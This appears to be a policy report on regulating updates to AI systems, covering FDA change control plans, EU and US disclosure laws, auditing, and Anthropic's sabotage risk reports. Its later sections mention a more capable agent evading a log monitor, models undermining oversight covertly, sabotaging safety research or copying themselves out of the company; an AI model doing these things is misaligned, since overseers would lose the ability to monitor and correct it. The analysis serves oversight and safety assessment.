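The retrained software works on the new scanner but is slightly worse than before on the old ones, so the company cannot release it. The FDA wants every protocol to state that if a change fails its test and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer will record the failure and not make the change. The company could instead give the retrained version just to hospitals with the new scanner, but only if its plan already allowed different versions for different hospitals.

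Without a plan, the company might now argue that 86% is close enough to 87%, or that the older scanners matter less. Either argument might be reasonable, but a company that has just paid for the retraining is badly placed to judge. The number of scans should be set in advance for the same reason. If the company had tested only 100 bleeds on the new scanner and found 92, the measured rate would have been the same, but the lower end of the confidence interval would have been about 85%, and the model would have failed. A company free to keep adding scans would eventually pass by luck.

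The company can retrain and try again, but the FDA asks manufacturers that reuse test data to explain how they will stop their developers from learning from it. Using fresh scans for each attempt would be safest, and limiting the number of attempts would be cheaper. The plan should also set a separate threshold for small bleeds, since all 32 bleeds the software missed on the new scanner could be small.

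### Changes that need a new submission

A change outside the plan normally sends the manufacturer back to the FDA, and so does a planned change that it cannot carry out as described. The FDA illustrates the boundary with invented devices:

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Claiming that it can also predict instability before it starts |
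| Skin lesion analyser for clinicians | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet a set standard | Use with heat-sensing cameras, or directly by patients |
| Adviser on ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, if the company has to determine the correct answers by a different method |
| Checker of feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity and more X-ray machines | Also looking for a collapsed lung |

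The ventilator case shows how strict the arrangement is. The company made a change that the FDA had approved in advance, but it used a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so the approval did not apply. In the intensive care case, retraining gave the model an unplanned ability, and the company may not advertise it until the FDA has reviewed the evidence.

Most changes to the plan also need a new submission. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under American law, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. If another company cites a device with a plan as its predicate, it must compare its own device with the predicate as it was before any changes under that plan, because the FDA has not examined the changed version. The changed version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

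### The draft on lifecycle management

A change control plan covers only changes that someone foresaw. In January 2025, the FDA published broader draft guidance on managing AI devices from design to retirement. It recommends that marketing submissions describe the model, its training and test data, its performance in different groups of patients, and the manufacturer's plans for monitoring it in use. Monitoring matters because a model's performance can decline even if the model stays the same, for example when a hospital buys new equipment or starts treating older patients.

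The document still appears to be a draft. In *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, Taylor (October 2026) reported that the agency had put the final version on its "B-list" for the 2027 fiscal year, which covers guidance it intends to publish only as resources permit. An assessor can use the draft as a checklist but should not treat it as settled policy.

Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee AI devices after they go on sale. The Congressional Research Service notes that some people want the agency to have such powers, while others think its existing powers are flexible enough.

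### What cleared devices disclosed, and how many were recalled

Outsiders who want to check a device usually have only the summary that the FDA publishes. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, read the summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA had authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the summaries described only retrospective studies, which use data that hospitals had already collected. The summaries reported no testing at more than one site for 93 devices and no sample size for 59, and they mentioned performance in different demographic groups for only 17.

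*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024) covered 692 devices and found little improvement. Only 3.6% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the test data, and 81.6% did not give their ages. Both studies examined only what the FDA makes public. The FDA receives more than it publishes, so a test missing from a summary may still have been run, but the gap leaves a hospital unable to tell whether a device was tested on patients like its own.

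*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) linked the FDA's list of AI devices to its recall records. Of 950 devices, 60 (about 6%) had been recalled, in 182 events. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation. The most common reason for recall was a diagnostic or measurement error.

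These figures do not measure how often the models themselves fail, because a recall in the United States may be a software correction rather than a withdrawal, and its cause may lie outside the AI. Large listed companies also had far more than their share of recalls, perhaps because they sell more units and monitor them better, so missing validation may not be the cause of the recalls. The timing of the recalls is more informative. If so many problems appear in the first year, regulators should monitor a device most closely just after its release, and probably also after a major update.

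### Europe: two laws for one device

In the European Union, all but the lowest-risk medical devices need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment almost always needs one. The manufacturer has to tell the notified body about substantial changes, and the body decides whether to reassess the device.

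The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties for high-risk AI, which includes any AI that is a product needing this kind of outside assessment or a safety component of one. The provider must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act also has a rule much like the American one. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider set out at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they need no new assessment.

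The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postpones these high-risk duties for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. It makes several other changes that affect devices:

- The European Commission may switch off particular AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. It must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the two sets of rules.
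- An AI system counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software meant solely for convenience or efficiency does not count, even inside a regulated product.
- Notified bodies for devices may assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026 without a separate designation.

That window closes in January 2028, about six months before the duties begin. If a notified body has not obtained its designation by then, its clients could be left without an assessor. The new definition of a safety component depends on the purpose the manufacturer declares, so manufacturers also have some control over how their products are classified. This matters less for a scan reader, which is a medical device in its own right.

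The amending regulation also clarifies a grace period. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a model before the duties begin, it can go on selling identical units without meeting those duties. A significant change to the design ends the exemption. This protects hospitals from losing devices that already work, but it gives manufacturers a reason to leave an old model unchanged. A company that knows how to fix a weakness in its scan reader may put off retraining if that would make the whole AI Act apply to the product. The Commission could reduce the problem by stating which kinds of retraining count as significant.

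### Britain's AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Britain's device regulator, has examined some of these problems with manufacturers in a trial programme called the AI Airlock. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) covers a pilot that ran from May 2024 to March 2025. Of 40 applicants, five took part and four finished.

AutoMedica tested a language model that retrieves passages from official treatment guidelines before answering clinical questions. It gave no invented answers to 436 questions, while a baseline model gave 23. However, a test of this size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 0.7%. The MHRA acknowledges that such errors may be too rare to appear before a product goes on sale, and wants guidance to stress reporting them after sale.

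Philips used a language model to write 4,000 artificial radiology reports and had people and another language model judge their quality. The MHRA was concerned that using one model to check another may reinforce errors they share instead of finding them. The MHRA has no guidance yet on when a manufacturer may use such artificial data as evidence. A third company, OncoFlow, tried several ways of explaining a model's output, and participants wanted clearer guidance on what to explain to whom.

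Newton's Tree, whose software monitors other AI products in hospitals, made the finding most relevant to updates. In a review of 180 reports from two hospitals, the company found a pattern of clinicians at one hospital relying too heavily on the AI. Tiredness, time pressure, distraction and inexperience contributed. A rule that requires a new assessment only when the model changes would miss this, because the staff's behaviour changed the risk. The MHRA also found that hospitals and manufacturers underuse its existing systems for reporting problems.

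### Loosening supervision in stages: Utah

A regulator can also approve a system provisionally and relax its supervision as evidence builds up. On 5 October 2026, Utah began such a pilot with an AI from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatment without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm from a mistake.

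The early stages can catch common errors but not rare ones. If one prescription in 200 were wrong, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no error in the first 100 patients and an 8% chance of seeing none in the first 500. These figures assume that the physician notices every error, which becomes less likely if nearly all the prescriptions are correct. Testing on 500 patients is probably enough for acne creams, but it would be far too few for a drug that can kill.

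The scheme counts patients, so if the company replaced the model at patient 501, the new model would start with only a weekly check, based on 500 decisions the old model made. A regulator that copies the scheme should restart the count after any change outside an approved plan.

### Updating a frontier model

The FDA has little experience with products built on frontier models. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised any device using generative AI. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess such devices before and after sale. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the approach under discussion as "competency-based".

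A regulator could still apply the logic of a change control plan to the invented AI agent. It would need to know which evidence each kind of update invalidates:

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Could a regulator approve it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the action classifier on more examples | Its miss rate and its overlap with the log monitor | Yes, with fixed thresholds and fresh test actions |
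| Serve a compressed copy of the same agent | The agent's test results, until a comparison shows that both versions behave alike | Yes |
| Support another type of database | None for existing customers if no model changes, but none covers the new type | Yes, if the plan names it |
| Let the agent delete backups | The argument that customers can recover lost data | No |
| Build the agent on a new frontier model | Nearly everything that depends on how the agent behaves | No |

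The last change also affects components that stay the same. The developer measured the classifier's 5% miss rate on the old agent's actions. A new agent may write longer scripts or use unfamiliar commands, so the classifier's miss rate may rise. The log monitor has the same problem, and a more capable agent may also be better at evading it. The change affects evidence about the backups less, because restoring a file doesn't depend on which model deleted it, but someone still has to check that the new agent cannot reach them.

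The FDA's approach depends on a stated purpose, which a general-purpose model lacks. When the intensive care alarm unexpectedly learned to predict instability, the FDA could stop the company from claiming that ability, and hospitals would not rely on it. If a new frontier model turns out to be able to find flaws in its customers' security, stopping the developer from advertising that ability does not remove it. A plan for a frontier model would therefore have to include tests for dangerous abilities that nobody intended, and any new dangerous ability would end the advance approval.

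Developers will object that they sometimes need to release a fix within hours, for instance when users find a way round a safeguard. Regulators could give standing approval to one kind of fix, in which the developer keeps the old classifier running beside the new one and blocks any action that either flags. The pair would catch everything the old classifier would have caught, so the developer would need to test only for false alarms before release. False alarms matter because customers who receive too many approval requests stop reading them.

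For a new base model, the regulator could use Utah's stages but count destructive actions rather than tasks, since most tasks include none. A person might have to approve each of the first 300 destructive actions, and someone independent would check afterwards that the agent had asked every time. If it had, that would support a failure rate below 1%, the figure the developer assumed for the agent.

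## Deciding what developers must disclose

Most of the figures an assessor needs, from a classifier's miss rate to the pass thresholds in a change control plan, come from the developer's files. Rules in the European Union, California and New York now require frontier developers to disclose some of what they know about risk. None of these rules requires a developer to list every learned component that a safety claim relies on, with its error rate and the assumptions made about it, although the European ones come fairly close.

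### The European model report

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, gives those companies a way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Commission's web page on the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

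Under that chapter, a signatory writes a Model Report before it releases a model. It gives the EU's AI Office a copy and may redact only what national security law requires.

The report must describe "all safety mitigations implemented" and "their limitations". A classifier that screens an agent's actions is a safety mitigation, so the developer must name it, but need not say that it is learned. The developer must also explain how it scored its evaluations, which should reveal whether it used an AI grader. The closest thing to a dependency list is a description of "how software components build or feed into each other", which the developer must keep on file but the AI Office sees only on request.

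The developer must report all evaluation results that bear on systemic risk, and its evaluations must test how well the mitigations work, including against people who try to defeat them. The report would therefore normally include a miss rate, but the developer does not have to give an uncertainty interval with it, and may express its overall estimate of a risk as a word such as "moderate". It must also attach at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. The invented developer's classifier missed 15 of 300 test actions, so there is a 77% chance that five random samples would include none of the misses. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should routinely do so.

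The Code's strongest requirements concern assumptions. The developer must explain what it assumes about how people will use the model and how they will build it into other systems. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification "would no longer hold", and update the report if one of them occurs.

These duties cover models, not the products other companies build on them, and only risks on the scale of weapons, major cyberattacks, mass manipulation or loss of control. A company that builds a database agent on someone else's model does not have to write a report. Even if the company had trained the model itself, one customer's lost records would hardly count as a systemic risk.

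### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), usually called SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When one of them releases a new model, it must also publish "summaries" of its risk assessments, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The developer does not have to name a classifier, give an error rate or state an assumption. It could probably comply by reporting that it had assessed the risk of cyberattacks, found it acceptable with safeguards in place, and used one outside evaluator.

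How much a developer must publish also depends on its own framework. The summaries cover only the assessments it made under that framework, so a developer that promises fewer assessments has fewer to publish. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a September 2026 complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control", and had not done so for its latest models.

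New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires the same summaries as California's law, but a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. Large developers must also file a "disclosure statement" with the state, which opened a portal for this on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The items the Act lists for this statement are the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and none of them concern its safeguards.

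Both states forbid "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. New York defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of damage. The ban would therefore not normally cover a false claim about how an agent treats one firm's records, although other laws on deceptive statements may apply.

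| | Must the developer name learned components? | Must it give error rates? | Must it state assumptions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In effect, for safeguards; graders appear only in the account of how it scored evaluations | It must report all relevant test results, but no interval | Yes, about use and about when its justification fails |
| California, SB 53 | No | No, only a summary of results | No |
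| New York, RAISE Act | No | No, only a summary of results | No |

None of the three makes a developer state whether two safeguards share a base model, although that can raise the expected harm severalfold.

All three leave room for more detail. The AI Office can already request most of the missing facts. New York's new office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California has yet to make in implementing its law, and describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. That is a good reason to ask for error rates early, because a regulator can't compare this year's safeguards with next year's from summaries alone.

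### One entry for each component

A regulator could require a short disclosure entry for every learned component on the dependency list. The entry would add how well each component works and when the developer would stop relying on it. The invented developer's entry for its action classifier might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the action classifier |
|---|---|
| Task | Flag destructive actions before they run, so that the gateway holds them for approval |
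| Claim it supports | The agent will not take a destructive action on a customer's system without approval |
| Assumptions | Every action passes through the gateway; customers' destructive actions resemble those in the test; approvers read what they approve |
| Test conditions | 300 destructive actions from past logs; no customers' own scripts and no deliberate attacks |
| Error rate | Missed 15 of 300, or 5% (95% interval 3% to 8%), against the developer's limit of 1%; false alarms not measured |
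| Who tested it | The developer's staff, who also labelled the actions; nobody outside the company |
| Known weak areas | Deletions inside customers' own scripts, for which the miss rate is unknown |
| Shared base model | Yes, with the log monitor, which also missed 6 of the 15 actions |
| Finding that would withdraw the claim | Any action that reaches a customer's system without passing through the gateway; or a month in which the classifier fails to flag more than 8% of the destructive actions on customers' systems |

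The error rate shows that the classifier falls short of the developer's own limit, so the developer shouldn't make the claim in its present form. It could instead claim that the classifier catches about 95% of destructive actions of the kinds tested. The developer would then use the last field to state what would disprove this narrower claim.

That field should state a threshold and who will monitor it. A developer that promises to reconsider "if significant new evidence emerges" has not committed to anything. Here, the customers' agents take about 830 destructive actions a month. If the true miss rate were still 5%, the observed monthly rate would almost never exceed 8% by chance, so a month above 8% would indicate that something had changed. The developer would need a way to count misses without relying on the classifier, such as a daily script that lists deletions on customers' systems.

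The field for weak areas is the one customers need most, because it tells them which permissions to withhold from the agent.

A developer that reports no known weak areas should also say how it searched for them, because a company that has never searched can truthfully report the same thing.

### Misleading wording and honest wording

Developers mostly describe their safeguards to the public in prose, which can mislead even when it contains no false numbers. Both versions in each row below describe the same evidence.

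| Misleading | Honest |
|---|---|
| "The system blocks destructive actions." | "A classifier blocked 285 of 300 test cases; performance against users who adapt is unknown." |
| "Our agent always asks before it deletes." | "The agent asked in all 1,000 test tasks, according to an AI grader whose accuracy nobody has checked." |
| "Two independent safeguards protect your data." | "A classifier and a monitor share a base model, and the monitor missed 6 of the 15 actions that the classifier missed." |
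| "We have seen no unapproved deletions." | "Our log monitor has reported no unapproved deletions. In tests it missed 5% of them." |

The misleading versions present a result as a property of the product. They omit the number of cases and who scored them, and they refer to "the system" when the evidence covers only one learned component. The honest versions are longer, but each still fits on a product page.

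The entry would also make the American bans on misleading statements easier to enforce where they apply. A developer accused of overstating a safeguard can argue that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. That argument is hard to defend if the developer had already filed an entry recording 15 misses in 300 tests.

In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI. The suit alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the suit as partly about deceptive safety claims. The allegations may not succeed, but a company that had published specific figures would at least be arguing about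 whether the figures were right rather than what a general assurance had meant.

### What to publish and what to withhold

Some of the information in a full entry would help attackers. If a developer published the phrasings that get past its classifier for weapon-related requests, people could use them the same day. The miss rate is much less useful to attackers, because they can find out whether an attempt works by making it. Customers cannot test for weaknesses as easily. A hospital, for example, would have to risk losing its own records to find out which delete commands a classifier misses.

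How much to publish should therefore depend on the kind of harm. Where the main danger is an accident, as with the agent's deletions, the developer should publish the weak areas in enough detail for customers to avoid them. Where the main danger is deliberate misuse, the developer should publish the rate and the test conditions, but give the details of successful attacks only to the regulator. Some cases involve both dangers, as when someone tries to trigger a deletion by hiding instructions in a document that the agent reads. The developer could then give customers the list of missed commands in confidence and tell the public only what kinds of command are on it.

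The regulator should receive the full entry in every case. In Europe, the AI Office gets the unredacted report, and the public gets a summary where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The developer may remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information, without telling readers what it removed. In California and New York, the developer must "describe the character and justification" of each redaction, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years, but it does not have to send the original to the state. A regulator should require both the unredacted report, as Europe does, and the explanation of redactions, as the two states do.

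Readers can't tell from either approach whether the missing material would have changed the conclusion. A developer can write "redacted to protect cybersecurity" over a trivial detail or over the most serious flaw in the product. It should also have to say whether the omission matters. For the classifier, the public summary might read: "We have withheld the 15 commands that the classifier missed, because an attacker could use them. Withholding them does not change the 5% miss rate, but customers who often use such commands will have a higher miss rate." The regulator, which has the 15 commands, can check whether this is true.

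A regulator that keeps every developer's weaknesses on file is an obvious target for hackers. New York's office must restrict access to the reports it receives on developers' internal use of their models. Those reports and reports of safety incidents are also exempt from the state's public records law. The exemption does not mention any other kind of report, so New York would have to decide how to protect disclosure entries before collecting them. Inspectors could read the most dangerous details at the developer's premises without taking a copy.

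Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding an entry. A developer can fill in every field without revealing its model's weights, design or training data. If a supplier's identity is confidential, the developer can report that two safeguards share a base model without naming the model. Disclosing a poor miss rate may reduce the company's sales, but knowing that a classifier misses 5% doesn't help a rival build a better one. A description of the test cases might help a competitor, so the developer could reasonably publish only an outline and give the regulator the full description.

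### Whether anyone will read it

Transparency rules can produce long documents that few people open. An entry partly avoids this because it is short and always has the same fields. An official can see in a minute that an interval is missing or that nobody outside the company ran a test, and can compare one developer's classifier with another's. The fields also inform decisions the regulator has to make anyway. The error rate and the overlap go into the residual-risk table, and the regulator uses the withdrawal finding to decide when to reopen the case. The regulator should remove any field that never changes a decision.

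A developer with 60 learned components might still submit 60 entries and leave the regulator to find the two that matter. The developer should therefore rank the entries by how much harm each component's failure would cause, and a named person should sign the ranking. One line would be enough for a component whose output someone else fully checks.

Fixed forms also encourage developers to copy last year's answers. The best check on this is to compare the entries with what later goes wrong. If customers lose data through a route the developer never listed as a weak area, the regulator should ask whether the developer looked for it, and read the developer's other entries with more suspicion.

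John Bailey argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank study of the California, New York and Illinois laws, that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The entry fits that argument fairly well, since it specifies what a developer must report and leaves the choice of safeguard open. Disclosure alone won't stop a developer from selling a product after reporting a 5% miss rate.

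### Protecting developers who report doubts

Suppose two companies sell similar agents. One publishes its classifier's miss rate of 5%, and the other advertises "industry-leading safeguards". Customers may choose the second, even if its classifier misses 10%. Bans on misleading statements can further discourage disclosure, because a cautious lawyer will advise the company to publish as few specific statements as it can. Requiring every developer to complete the same disclosure fields would prevent companies from withholding this information.

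Even when developers use a common form, their rates are not fully comparable, because a developer that tests on hard cases will report a worse rate than one that tests on easy ones. Developers should therefore publish the test conditions with every rate. It would be better still if the regulator supplied some of the test cases and kept them private, so that at least part of every developer's result is comparable.

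Disclosing doubts also carries legal risks. A developer that writes "no test included customers' own scripts" gives evidence to anyone who later sues it over a lost database. The European Code begins to address this by stating that reporting a serious incident is "not an admission of wrongdoing". A regulator could extend this to doubts that a developer reports before any harm occurs, and promise not to penalise the developer for the doubt itself. The promise should not stop the regulator from limiting what the agent can do, which may be necessary until the developer resolves a serious doubt. A developer that reports a weakness and then does nothing about it for a year should lose the protection.

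The people who know about a weak area are often engineers or contractors, and they need protection from retaliation by their employer. The Code lists not retaliating against staff who inform the authorities only as one example of a healthy risk culture, though EU whistleblower law applies separately. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who is protected. Protection should extend to everyone who contributes to an entry, including contractors who label the test cases, since they may be the first to notice wrong labels.

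## Auditing the claim

A disclosure entry records what a developer believes, or is willing to admit, about its own component. An outside auditor with access to the developer's files and systems finds out whether the entry is true and whether the safety claim follows from it. No auditor has time to check everything, so the value of an audit depends largely on what the auditor chooses to check.

### From the claim to the findings

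The auditor first gets the developer to sign a claim specific enough that a test could show it to be false. "The agent will not take a destructive action without approval" doesn't specify which agent or customers it covers, or how often the agent may fail. An auditor could test the narrower claim that, on supported databases with default permissions, the current release lets fewer than one in 10,000 destructive actions go ahead without a recorded click of approval.

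In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that auditors can yet check safety claims about the gravest risks. Cotra, who works at METR, a non-profit that assesses frontier models, considers companies' claims about loss of control too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra argues that outside investigators should instead produce new evidence about the danger and publish as much of it as they can. An auditor can do this when a developer will not make its claim precise, but should also report the refusal.

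The auditor then needs the dependency list. The auditor should draft one from system diagrams and interviews before reading the developer's, because gaps are hard to see in a finished list. Any component that appears only in the auditor's draft is a finding. The auditor also has to check that each listed safeguard was switched on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months of exchanges with contractors.

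The auditor can decide which components to examine by changing one figure at a time in the residual-risk table and seeing how much the total changes. For the hypothetical agent, the total was 69 permanent losses per million tasks.

| Change to the developer's figures | Losses per million tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 69 |
| The classifier misses 2.5% of destructive actions instead of 5% | 60 |
| The monitor misses 5% of what the classifier misses, instead of 40% | 52 |
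| The chance that the tests were unrepresentative is 1% instead of 5% | 30 |
| That chance is 20% | 216 |
| The test grader passed every failure it saw | 69 |

The auditor should therefore spend most of the audit checking whether the test actions resemble what happens on customers' systems. The grader does not affect this total, because the table already assumes that the agent never asks for approval. The grader would matter if the developer claimed credit for the agent's training.

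Rerunning the developer's 300 test actions would show whether the developer reported the results accurately, but not whether those actions were representative. So the auditor reruns a small sample of them and designs a new test with 300 destructive actions drawn from customers' logs and scripts. If the classifier missed 30 of the new actions, the 95% interval for its miss rate would run from about 7% to 14%, and the developer could no longer claim 5%.

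The developer's file mostly contains evidence that the claim is true, so the auditor has to look elsewhere for evidence that it is false. Support tickets are a good place to start, because a customer who asks for deleted data back may have lost it without approving the deletion, and the ticket exists whether or not a learned component detected the failure. The auditor should also ask for test results from versions that the developer abandoned, talk to staff who opposed the release, and spend a few days trying to make the agent delete something without an approval click.

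Finally, the auditor should list what nobody could check, including everything requested but not received, and state whether each item could have changed the conclusion. The report should also specify when the conclusion expires. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that findings expire automatically once one of their main assumptions stops holding, because an accurate conclusion about a frontier model can become misleading within days or weeks.

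### Company engineers and notified bodies

Aviation and medical-device regulators rely on others to do much of this checking. The FAA lets aircraft manufacturers appoint some of their own engineers to approve designs on its behalf. These engineers know the product and can see almost everything, but the manufacturer pays their salaries and decides their promotions.

The arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Its flight-control software, which had no learned component, could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Some of the engineers acting for the FAA knew of this test and did not tell the agency. Congress responded by requiring the FAA to individually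 approve the engineers who act for it and by outlawing pressure on them.

A notified body, which certifies medical devices in the European Union, is separate from the manufacturer, but the manufacturer chooses and pays it, and it sees less than an employee would. The German company TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times, always with notice, and never inspected PIP's business records or ordered tests on the implants. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. Purchase records could have exposed the fraud, because PIP was buying too little of the approved material for the number of implants it sold. European law now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

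The Boeing engineers had evidence against the claim and did not pass it on, while TÜV Rheinland did not look for such evidence. An auditor of a frontier developer therefore needs extensive access, a duty to report to someone other than the developer, and the right to inspect without notice.

### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit, with AAL-1 giving the least confidence. These levels apply to the audit, unlike aviation's levels A to D, which apply to a component and are based on the harm it could cause.

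| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Use of several versions of a model, with safety classifiers on or off; its written reasoning; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents and safeguards | Abilities that need skilled testing to reveal; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
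| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of logs; safety cases; past incidents; staff interviews | Careless practice; favourable results picked from a larger set | Problems outside the samples; secret systems; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception; flaws common to the whole industry |
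| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware inspections; unannounced visits; several independent teams | Active deception by the developer | In principle, no significant deception |

They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, though they thought heavy investment might change that during 2027. Some of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, and would gain from the demand.

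For the hypothetical agent, an AAL-1 auditor could run new destructive actions through the classifier and count how many it misses. To check whether every action on customers' systems passes through the gateway, the auditor would need AAL-2 because the check requires logs. At that level, auditors also confirm that customers receive the same model the auditors tested.

A high assurance level does not mean that the product is safe. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that the safeguards are very poor. A developer that advertises an "AAL-2 audit" without its conclusion is therefore disclosing only how thorough the audit was.

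### Anthropic's first risk reports

Anthropic has published several assessments of the risk from its models, and METR has reviewed them. These assessments and reviews are probably the most complete public record of outsiders checking a frontier developer's safety argument.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues mainly assessed Claude Opus 4. They judged the risk that its misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not completely negligible". They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They avoided the term "safety case" in the title because they were describing the risk they found, not arguing that it fell below a limit set in advance.

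An internal Anthropic team and METR both reviewed the company's pilot sabotage risk report. Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts and other nonpublic material for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Both reviews endorsed the report's risk rating but doubted some of its arguments and evidence.

Anthropic kept the "very low" rating in February 2026. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 relied on experience with earlier models, an assessment of the new model's behaviour, and the claim that the model could not undermine that assessment. The sabotage section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, has a similar structure. METR reviewed the 11 February version of the Opus 4.6 report. After Anthropic revised it, METR (2026) published a second review, of the 3 March version. For this work, METR saw five passages missing from the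 public text and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

In its February risk report, Anthropic also argued that its models posed little catastrophic risk by automating AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR reviewed the argument again after Anthropic proposed changes, and published both reviews with an appendix on the differences. Other auditors should do the same, because readers who saw only the final review would not know how weak the argument was before the auditor intervened.

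### How the August report reaches its estimate

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had by 15 July, including Model 2, which it used only internally. The report estimates the total expected catastrophic harm from misalignment that safeguards fail to prevent. It does not count honest mistakes as misalignment, such as an agent deleting a customer's records through a misunderstanding.

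Anthropic divides misalignment into types, and the formula for each is

risk = P(it occurs) × harm if it occurs × share of that harm not prevented

Tests should reveal "pervasive" misalignment, which appears across a wide range of inputs, but they could miss "context-dependent" misalignment, which appears only under narrow conditions.

| Type of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement of the danger | Would safeguards prevent catastrophe? |
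|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Three further claims support the table. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving signs. The second is that Anthropic's list of eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company, is complete enough. The third is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

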